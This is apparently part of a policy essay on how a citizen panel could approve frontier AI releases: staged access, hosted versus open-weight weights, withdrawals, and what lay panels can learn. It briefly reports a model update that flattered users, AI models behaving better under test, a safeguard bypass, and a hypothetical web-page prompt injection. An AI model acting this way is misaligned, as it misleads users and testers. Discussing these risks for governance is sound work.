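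The FRONTIER bill would mostly require companies to disclose information. The anonymous analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as a visibility bill with a "big stick attached". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-led the original bill, has since revised it. Under the July version, as described in her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks before or when it released the model. The report could therefore appear on the same day as the model. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary for a possible emergency order. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion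 of damage.

Under the July version, the verifiers would also judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Measuring the risk is a job for specialists, but deciding how many expected deaths to accept in exchange for a better research assistant is a moral and political judgement. A private company that the developer chooses and pays seems poorly suited to making that judgement, and a citizen panel has a much better claim to make it.

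There is also disagreement about who should do the testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government has to do it at first, because there is no market of independent private testers yet, and could hand over some of the work later. Khan adds that with only about five frontier companies to cover, a government team could be quicker and more independent than a new private industry. Although that industry is not yet mature, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

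Government testers are not necessarily independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House wants an American company to win a race, or wants to punish one that has annoyed it, a panel that relies on those officials would inherit the bias. The panel could guard against this by hearing from at least two sets of testers who answer to different people.

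None of this is law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes separate Senate talks on a power to block such models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court, but no text had been published as of September. If Congress passed SAFE AI, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months, so several generations of models would probably come out before the full system began.

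### What drug approval teaches

Supporters of release approval often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. A company may not sell a new drug until the FDA has reviewed the trial evidence and approved it. Most drugs that enter human trials are never approved, so the requirement changes what reaches the market.

The main lesson of thalidomide concerns what happens when a regulator's deadline passes without a decision. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. An American company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had no proof that it was dangerous, but she found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. Late in 1961, doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress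 changed the default, so that companies could sell a new drug only after the FDA had approved it, and required them to show that drugs were effective as well as safe.

Kelsey needed only the authority to say that the file was not good enough. A panel could use the same authority when reviewing Heron. When Apollo said it could not assess Opus 4.6 without more experiments, such a panel could have asked Anthropic to allow time for them.

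Delaying approval also harms people. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs per year fell by more than half after the 1962 US drug law, and argued that patients lost more than they gained. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. American drug trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective drug. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated that the best figure would be between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. The FDA was therefore too strict on pancreatic cancer drugs and slightly too lenient on prostate cancer drugs.

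The same reasoning applies to Heron. A panel should demand less evidence for a version that only helps hospitals read scans than for one that will run unsupervised on millions of computers, so a single pass mark would be wrong for most releases.

Deadlines do not fully solve the problem either. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to fund reviews, and the FDA has worked to target dates. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the same concern applies to AI testers who have 30 days.

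AI differs from drugs in several ways that matter for approval. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out that AI products are harder to define, that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms, that harm can spread well beyond the user, and that many companies contribute to the finished system. Unlike a drug, an AI system can also change after approval and can behave better when it is being tested.

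Drug trials have another advantage over pre-release AI tests. By the time the FDA decides, hundreds or thousands of patients have taken the drug under supervision and been compared with a group that has not. Heron's file contains mostly laboratory results. The closest equivalent to a drug trial would be a supervised trial with a limited number of customers, which Larkfield can run only if it keeps control of the weights.

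### Hosted and open-weight releases

If Larkfield hosts Heron, the panel can approve the model and its safeguards together, because users cannot remove the filters and Larkfield can repair any that fail. If Larkfield publishes the weights, users can strip the safeguards out, so good results in safeguard tests matter much less. In that case, the panel should judge Heron by what a skilled person trying to misuse it could do with it.

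Testers can estimate how dangerous a skilled person could make a model by trying to do it themselves. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting model still did worse than o3, a model OpenAI already hosted, and that this contributed to the decision to publish. The method is sensible, but it gives only a lower limit on the danger, because anyone who still has a copy of the weights can use methods invented after the test.

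A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models then resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of such material, far more than safeguards added after training could withstand. But they could still use the information if it was supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

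Moonshot, a Chinese company, took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed less than a fifth of the improvement. A panel told only that Moonshot had cut the model's hacking skills would have been misled.

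Moonshot released the model on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. In the 12 days between, it could have narrowed access or switched the service off. After that, it could stop offering its own copy but could do nothing about copies that others held.

The two decisions deserve different standards of evidence. Let $p$ be the chance that Heron is harmful, $B$ the benefit if it is safe, and $L$ the loss if it is not. Release is worthwhile when

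$$(1-p)B > pL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

For an open-weight release, $B$ is 100 and $L$ is 2,000, so the panel should accept a risk of up to 4.8%. Suppose that if Larkfield hosted Heron instead, it would notice the harm and shut Heron down after a tenth of the damage. Then $L$ is 200 and the acceptable risk rises to 33%. When some harmful models can recognise the test, Heron's risk is 5.2%, which is too high for an open-weight release but well below the limit for hosted access.

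Even a Heron with a 2.4% risk, which is under both limits, is better hosted at first. By these figures, hosting is worth about 93 and publishing about 49, so publishing would be the better choice only if it brought more than about 44 in extra benefit. Unlike hosting, publishing lets researchers examine the weights and hospitals keep patients' records on their own machines, and it prevents any company or government from cutting users off. The size of these benefits is debatable, but delaying most of them by a few months would do little harm.

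The advantage of hosting also depends on Larkfield noticing the harm and being willing to act. If nobody monitors the service, or if Larkfield refuses to give up the revenue, $L$ is 2,000 in both cases. Some consequences of hosted release are permanent even if Larkfield acts. A rival can distil Heron from its answers, and an attacker who used Heron to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows the flaw after Larkfield closes the account.

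Larkfield should therefore need separate approvals for hosting the model and for publishing its weights, and the first should not create any expectation of the second. Twelve days between them would be short. Apollo had about that long with Opus 4.6, and many harms from real use, such as a slow rise in fraud, would take longer to show up.

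## Approving wider access after release

If the panel approves hosted access to Heron for a thousand companies, Larkfield will soon want to widen that access. The panel can then draw on a record of real use. But rules for which changes should need approval are hard to write, and switching a model off becomes more disruptive as more people rely on it.

### How access widens

| What changes | Example for Heron | Is there a clear moment for approval? |
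|---|---|---|
| Number of users | From a thousand companies to everyone with a phone | No, growth is gradual |
| Kind of users | From security teams to schoolchildren | Yes, when Larkfield opens Heron to a new group |
| Price | A cheaper plan, then a free one | Only for the free plan |
| Tools | A web browser, then an email account | Yes, at each new tool |
| Autonomy | From single answers to a night of unsupervised work | Partly, because tasks can lengthen little by little |
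| Fine-tuning | Customers train their own hosted copies further | Yes, when Larkfield first offers it |
| Safeguards | Filters block fewer requests | Rarely, because staff adjust filters all the time |

Fine-tuning is further training on a customer's own examples. Larkfield can offer it without handing over the weights, but the training may weaken Heron's refusals.

One launch can change several of these things at once. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the GPT-5.6 series included a model that performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, and an "ultra" mode in which the model hands parts of a complex task to helper agents. A panel looking only at user numbers would have missed both changes.

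A developer can loosen safeguards for some users without launching a new model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable for general use but limits Mythos, the less restricted version, to vetted organisations. A security team gets Mythos once Anthropic accepts its application. Each acceptance widens access slightly, and a panel could not review every one.

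It can also be unclear whether a change widens access. Anthropic launched an earlier model, Fable 5, with biology filters that it expected to block many harmless questions, and worked on improving them after release. A more accurate filter lets more requests through, but the extra ones may all be harmless.

### Writing a trigger

Suppose Heron's user base grows by 3% a week. It doubles about every 23 weeks without anyone at Larkfield deciding to double it. If the law requires approval at each doubling, the panel makes about 20 decisions as Heron grows from a thousand users to a billion. Requiring approval at each tenfold increase reduces that to six, but the last approval covers growth from 100 million users to a billion.

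Users are also hard to count. If one corporate customer built Heron into an app that ten million people downloaded in a month, Larkfield's customer list would not change, and Larkfield might not know how many people were using Heron.

Small changes can also be risky in combination. A web browser, an email account and permission to work overnight may each be safe enough alone. With all three, Heron could follow a malicious instruction on a web page and email a customer's contacts before anyone woke up. If each change is judged separately, all three could be approved without anyone considering the combination.

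The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the most detailed attempt at a trigger. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has two levels of reassessment.

At the lighter level, a company runs quick tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies beforehand. It can define the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute, or what the model's tools and permissions let it do.

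The second level is a full reassessment of the risks. A company must do one whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The examples include:

- further training, new tools or more inference compute that materially change what the model can do;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other software;
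- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- new findings that cast doubt on the earlier tests.

If a deliberate change to the model triggers the reassessment, the company must finish reassessing the model before it offers the change to customers. The company must also update the safety report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it at the top of the company's range within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

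Under these rules, Larkfield would probably have to reassess Heron before giving it an email account. It is less clear whether growth from one million to 100 million users would require a reassessment. User access can trigger quick tests, but the number of users is not among the examples for a full reassessment, and Larkfield could argue that more people were using Heron in the same way. If a customer's app changed how people used Heron, Larkfield would have a "reasonable amount of time" after finding out to reassess it.

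The word "materially" gives the company wide discretion, and the company also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Office receives the report, but the company does not have to wait for its answer. The code therefore triggers reassessment, but an approval point would need a stricter rule. However, the Commission's enforcement powers over models already on sale include recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

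The code requires a company to list, before release, the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would stop holding. This list would be a good way to decide which plans go to a citizen panel. If Larkfield's argument for Heron assumes that all customers are vetted businesses, a plan to sell Heron to the public breaks that assumption and should go to the panel. Larkfield would be tempted to keep its list short and vague, so independent testers should be able to add to it.

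The panel could also approve limits instead of individual changes. It might allow Heron up to a million users, a browser but no email account, and tasks of up to four hours. Larkfield could then change access freely within those limits but would have to apply again before exceeding any of them. This handles combinations of changes better than a list of separate triggers, though Larkfield would ask for generous limits at the start.

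### What only real use reveals

After release, Larkfield learns what people use Heron for, how they try to misuse it, what goes wrong, and sometimes how it affects them. Some of this surprises the developer. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not given this enough attention in its safety work.

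Larkfield would hold most of the evidence about use, but it would not keep all of it for long. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the company launched Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. If Larkfield followed the same rule, the transcripts behind a fraud discovered after two months might already be gone. Anthropic is also preparing a system in which prompts and answers stay on the customer's own infrastructure and automated monitoring runs there. This would protect privacy better but make it harder for a panel's investigators to see what happened.

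Most of the evidence about Heron's effects on people is held outside Larkfield. Schools know whether pupils' writing has got worse, banks know about fraud, and hospitals know who has arrived in a crisis, but they may not know whether Heron was involved. Larkfield knows who used Heron but not what happened to them afterwards. Someone with legal access to both sets of data would have to combine them.

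*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's disclosure rules as an attempt to produce more evidence about risk for government bodies to check. The EU's code goes further on outside access, normally requiring signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions and to the versions with the fewest safeguards.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. A company has two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Anthropic found out in August 2026 about a break-in from January, so even with a five-day deadline, the report would have come about seven months after the break-in.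 Deadlines don't help with a slow decline in pupils' writing, because there is no incident to report.

Some problems show up quickly. The government learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of release. But a rise in fraud might take months to appear in bank statistics, and effects on education could take years, so a panel that hears an application every six weeks would often have little new evidence about either.

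A small trial can also miss harm because it is rare. If Heron seriously harms a fraction $p$ of its users, the chance that a trial with $n$ users includes at least one case is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a harm affects one user in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 users has a 1% chance of including a case. Larkfield would need about 300,000 users for a 95% chance. Even then, one case would probably not stand out, because the same harm happens to people who have never used Heron.

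OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so these percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. At those rates, a trial with 1,000 users would include one or two people in each group, or none.

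These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness, because people already in distress may turn to it. Some may also get help they would not have had otherwise. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers need to compare users with similar people who do not have access. Larkfield could make this kind of comparison possible for Heron by opening it first in regions chosen at random, and the panel could require this before wider access leaves no one to compare users with.

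Other harms appear only once use is widespread. If a thousand people write job applications with Heron, they may get an advantage, but if ten million do, employers may stop reading application letters. A subtle flaw in the code that Heron writes is manageable at one bank but a much bigger problem if every bank has it. Criminals will also put more effort into attacking a model that everyone uses.

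The people in a trial may also differ from later users. Testing with security teams at large companies can show a lot about how well a model finds software flaws, but not how it affects lonely teenagers. Vetting widens this difference because it excludes the people most likely to misuse the model.

### Staged releases in practice

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing short texts, in an early example of staged release. It feared that people would use the model for fake news and spam, so in February it published the weights of a version with 124 million parameters and held back the full one, which had 1.5 billion. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

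The nine months gave researchers time to study smaller versions and work on ways to detect machine-written text. But OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps, because each one made model weights public. Others could also build such a model, and two computer science graduates trained and published their own full-sized version in August, about ten weeks before OpenAI released the original.

In 2026, companies widened access to hosted models in stages because of the models' hacking skills. In early April, Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic named Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months.

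Anthropic then wanted to extend Mythos access to around 70 more companies. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint, as Axios's *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported. Here an outside body objected to wider access, much as a panel would. But the government also used AI, so its objection about computing power may have partly reflected its interests as a customer.

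On 2 June, after several weeks of talks with the government and others, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. The White House had opposed adding about half that many. Each new member had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also explained that the public could not have a model with these skills yet because neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards.

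A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, with what the company called its strongest safeguards ever. The safeguards may well have been nearly finished on 2 June, since Anthropic had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch. But a panel that had approved access for the 150 members on the understanding that general release was not imminent would have had to meet again within days.

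Refusing to widen access also has drawbacks. It leaves the advantage with those who got access first, which in this case included some of the largest companies in the world. Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without good safeguards. If that was right, a hospital or water company outside the programme had limited time to fix its software.

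OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a much shorter period of limited access. The US government asked OpenAI before the launch to limit the model to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked a company to restrict a launch in advance. Axios reported that the preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, and The Decoder reported that the government would approve access customer by customer. The public got the model on 9 July, after a federal testing centre ran more tests.

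In 13 days, 20 companies could show whether the filters got in the way of ordinary work, which was one of OpenAI's stated aims for the preview, but not much about how GPT-5.6 would affect the public. The delay was probably more useful as extra time for government testing than as a trial of real use. The decision also had no binding standards, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* pointed out, so outsiders could not know which test result would have led to a refusal.

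OpenAI went along with the process but did not want it to become permanent, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending against attacks. This is a fair objection to officials approving customers one at a time, but a weaker one to a panel that sets general conditions for each stage.

### Switching off a hosted model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with poor ideas and encouraged their anger or doubts. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

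OpenAI later explained that the update had done well in automated tests and that users in a limited trial had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. People tend to like flattery, so a trial that measured their approval was bound to miss the problem, however many people took part.

This withdrawal was easy because the old version still existed and users had been content with it a few days earlier. But OpenAI could not take back the advice the new version had already given. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, and some of them had presumably acted on bad encouragement.

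Withdrawing GPT-4o itself was much harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with almost no warning. Many users were upset, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within a day or so, OpenAI promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then only about 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, but that was several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again.

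The August episode shows how briefly a withdrawal may last when users object. GPT-4o had been available for about 15 months, whereas the April update had been out for three days. OpenAI's reasons in August were commercial and practical, so the episode does not show what would happen if a company withdrew a dangerous model.

The US government forced a much larger withdrawal on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

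The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. This shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, and can withdraw it from only some users if it has already built a way to tell them apart. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, for a group of over 100 American companies and agencies. A partial return was much easier because these organisations were known. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

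It is unclear whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same software flaws. In one case the researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including one from OpenAI and one from Moonshot. If so, attackers could still get the same help from other models. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published its order. Fortune (2026) could not establish what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government.

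The drawbacks are easier to see. The public lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost access for at least two. Since Fable 5 returned, users have also had more harmless coding requests blocked, because Anthropic added a filter that stops the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic objected that if regulators recalled a model for every narrow weakness, nobody could release a frontier model, because all safeguards have such weaknesses. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and transparent law. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has since proposed a way to score these weaknesses. The score depends on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the method works for, how easy the method is to use and how easy it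 is to find. Before widening access to Heron, a panel could decide what score would require Larkfield to narrow access again.

### Dependence

Mykola Kondratiuk, a software developer, had an important workflow running on Fable 5 when Anthropic switched the model off. *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night* (Kondratiuk, 2026) describes moving the workflow to a backup model the next day. The instructions needed rewriting, and the backup used a different format for calling other software. A reader of the account was most worried by silent failures, where a step could do nothing without raising an error. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so dependence can form quickly.

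Larger companies had the same problem in more places. Gartner, a research firm, advised them to list every process that used the withdrawn models, rank the processes by importance, and pause any work where a weaker substitute would be unacceptable. It also advised them to find out which teams had built their working habits around the models. A company that has to make such a list after losing the models did not know how much it depended on them.

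A simple calculation shows why dependence changes the decision. Suppose new evidence suggests that Heron may be harmful, with probability $p$. If it is, leaving it on will do another 500 of damage. Switching it off costs $C$ in disrupted work, whether Heron is harmful or not. The panel should switch it off when

$$500\,p > C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{500}.$$

In the first month, when few people rely on Heron, $C$ might be 10, and a 2% chance of harm is enough to justify switching it off. A year later, when hospitals and banks depend on it, $C$ is 100, and the panel needs to be more than 20% sure of harm. A 10% risk would therefore justify switching Heron off in the first month but not a year later.

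Larkfield has already spent the money on training, but the panel can still avoid this disruption by leaving Heron on. Even a panel that reasons perfectly will therefore find it harder to withdraw a widely used model, and it should consider this when it decides whether to widen access.

Real panels would also face pressure. A company with many dependent customers has many allies, and Larkfield could encourage dependence on purpose, for example by selling Heron cheaply to public services. Investors can add to the pressure. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June 2026, and that the government's ability to turn off its models could threaten the sale. He also cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Larkfield might likewise resist a panel that could only ask it to switch Heron off.

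The panel can keep $C$ down by attaching conditions to each approval. For example, it could require Larkfield to keep an older model running for customers to switch to. Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale by sending requests that Fable 5's filters block to the older Claude Opus 4.8. If a good substitute cut the cost of switching Heron off from 100 to 30, the panel could act on a 6% risk instead of waiting for 20%.

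A substitute helps less when people are attached to a particular model. In August 2025, many ChatGPT users wanted GPT-4o back even though they had a newer, more capable model. For a version of Heron that acts as a companion, the panel might do better to limit access until it knows more about how attached people become.

Larkfield could also run drills for business customers, switching Heron off for an hour at an announced time every few months, much as hospitals test their backup generators. It would then report to the panel what stopped working. If a hospital could not cope without Heron for an hour, the panel would know to deal with that before giving more hospitals access.

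## What a part-time citizen panel can judge

At every approval point, the panel has to be able to understand what it receives, whether that is a forecast, a system card or a year of incident reports. No panel has ruled on a frontier model, so the nearest evidence comes from groups of ordinary people who spent a few days discussing AI for other purposes. They learned the vocabulary quickly but much less about how AI works, and by the end very few still answered "don't know".

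### Panels that have discussed AI

In October 2023, 40 randomly selected Americans met by video over eight days for the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, according to Brookings. Zhang (2024), who organised the assembly, reports in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that eight computer scientists and AI ethicists explained to members how AI works, how the law treats it, and what systems companies and governments build from browsing histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data. Members weighed the benefits of these systems against the risks and discussed who should be accountable for harm.

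Most participants wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. They also agreed that a system that violates people's rights does serious harm even if it is "technically correct". By the end, nearly all felt able to explain what AI is and does, though this is their own estimate of what they had learned.

South Korea's presidential Committee for Basic Society asked 200 citizens a much broader question in September 2026: what should a "basic society" look like in the AI era? Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026) described the plan the day before it began. The organisers recruited members aged 15 or over by dialling random phone numbers, and reserved half the seats for people under 35, who will live with the changes longest. Members would study at home for ten days, then meet for two. They would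 not vote for or against anything. In October, 20 of them would join 20 experts to turn the discussion into policy proposals on income, jobs, public services and funding, due in November. Because experts would help shape the proposals, it may be hard to tell which conclusions came from the citizens.

Other panels have had similar amounts of time. The EPFL AI Center, at a Swiss technical university, gave 40 citizens four days in November 2025. *Gen(Z)AI*, by Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, reports on a Canadian youth assembly of 100 people aged 17 to 23 that ran for seven months in four cities. At six hours a day, the American assembly had about 48 hours, the Swiss one 24, and the Korean one 12 plus study at home. In a 2020 survey of panels on all subjects, the OECD found that full citizens' assemblies averaged about 19 days, spread over most of a year, and smaller panels averaged about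 four days.

These panels discussed responsibility, general rules and the kind of society people want. None appears to have received a technical file on a particular model and had to answer yes or no, so they are only indirect evidence of how a panel would handle Heron.

### What members learn

In November 2025, Meta and Stanford University held an online forum on AI glasses with 319 Americans. The glasses can record and interpret what the wearer sees. Participants received briefing papers that an advisory committee had vetted, discussed proposals in small groups and questioned experts. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) tested their knowledge before and after the forum.

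| Topic of the question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| What it means for a language model to hallucinate | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

Participants got much better at definitions, but afterwards fewer than half could say how AI models learn, and only about one in seven knew what data language models use.

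This may reflect the teaching as much as the people. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers an earlier forum on chatbots, which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States attended over one weekend in October 2023. The share of Germans who correctly said what data language models train on rose from 27.7% to 41.3%, but the share of Americans rose only from 19.5% to 24.4%. The Brazilians got slightly worse at defining how a chatbot works. On questions with one right answer, gains tended to come with fewer "don't know" answers, which suggests that participants were filling gaps in their knowledge more than giving up false beliefs. False beliefs may be harder to change, and people would bring many of them to a panel on Heron.

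The figures probably overstate the effect of deliberation a little. People who take the same quiz twice may look up the answers in between, and the 2025 knowledge results are not adjusted for any improvement in the control group, which only filled in the surveys. The 2023 forum had 1,108 people in its control groups, but about 74% of the people assigned to those groups finished, compared with 39% of those invited to deliberate. Those who deliberated were therefore probably keener than average.

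A panel on Heron would have more than a weekend, and its teachers could focus on what members need to understand the file. Members could probably learn within a few hours what it means for a model to solve a problem in one of 30 attempts. They seem much less likely to be able to learn to judge whether the testers had elicited Heron's best performance.

### How opinions move

At the forum on AI glasses, opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support for having no rules on their use in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%, and support for letting schools and workplaces set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. Other opinions hardly changed. For example, support for letting companies decide how people use the glasses in public went from 22.7% to 23.9%.

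The share of participants with no opinion on self-directed recording fell from 13.3% to 3.9%, although participants had learned little about how the technology works. This is reasonable for AI glasses, because nobody needs to understand a language model to object to a stranger filming them. It would be more worrying for Heron, since members might feel ready to vote on a hacking test they hadn't understood. The ballot should therefore include an option to say that the file isn't good enough to decide on.

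What people hear may affect which way their views shift. In all ten national groups in Meta's forums from 2023 to 2025, the share of participants who saw AI as good for their own lives rose after deliberation, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. *Views on AI Existential Risk* found that worry increased among 89 people at a public event at Harvard.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's average estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. These results are compatible, because someone can like a chatbot and fear its successors. The audience had chosen to attend, and the study had no control group. Still, whoever briefs the panel on Heron could probably shift its opinion by a few points, which would be enough to decide a close vote.

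Wording can matter even more. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the response with a certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. When the same response was described as leaving 400 people to die, 22% of a separate group chose it. Larkfield could likewise tell the panel that 97.6% of models that pass its test are safe, while a critic could say that about one in 40 is harmful.

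Discussion can reduce this effect if the group is mixed. Druckman and Nelson (2003) found that the framing effect disappeared when people talked with others who had read a differently framed article, but not when they had all read the same one. The forum on AI glasses also asked participants to imagine that many people wear them ten years from now. After deliberation, 85.5% wanted users to control recording today and 82.6% wanted the same in the imagined future. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but the same people answered both questions and may have wanted to be consistent.

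Good presentation can also make the mathematics easier. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors problems about what a positive medical test means. The doctors got 10% right when the problems used percentages and 46% right when they used counts of patients. The earlier calculation for Heron is also simple in counts. Of 1,000 such models, 900 are safe and 100 are harmful. The test passes 810 of the safe ones and 20 of the harmful ones, so 20 of the 830 that pass are harmful, or 2.4%.

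### Error and deference

Critics of lay panels complain that members would get technical matters wrong and that they would simply do what the experts told them. Both could be true of the same panel, because members who cannot follow an argument may side with the most impressive witness and repeat that witness's mistakes.

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) asked mock jurors to decide whether a chemical had caused a man's illness. When the scientific testimony was complex, the jurors found an expert with better credentials more persuasive. When it was simple, they relied on what the expert said, and credentials made little difference. Larkfield's own scientists would often have the best credentials in the room, so using plain language helps guard against the panel simply deferring to them.

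A common defence of large groups goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If 201 members each have a 55% chance of being right and err independently, a majority will be right about 92% of the time. But if each has a 45% chance, the majority will be right only about 8% of the time. Independence is also unlikely, because all the members hear the same witnesses. If everyone follows one expert who is right 70% of the time, the panel will be right 70% of the time, whether it has 12 members or 1,000. A second team of testers would help more than extra members.

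Defenders also reply that anyone else who might make the decision would rely on experts too. A Commerce Secretary cannot personally check a hacking test, and most chief executives probably could not either. This is a good reply, but officials have permanent staff who get to know a company over years. A panel would need its own technical staff to be in the same position.

Panels sometimes disagree with official judgements. Members of a Belgian citizens' panel were surprised that the EU's AI Act treats deepfakes as low risk, and recommended treating them as high risk, according to Connected by Data's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024). At the launch of the panel's report, people discussed whether the Act already classifies some political deepfakes as high risk. The members may therefore have misunderstood part of the law but still been right about how harmful deepfakes are.

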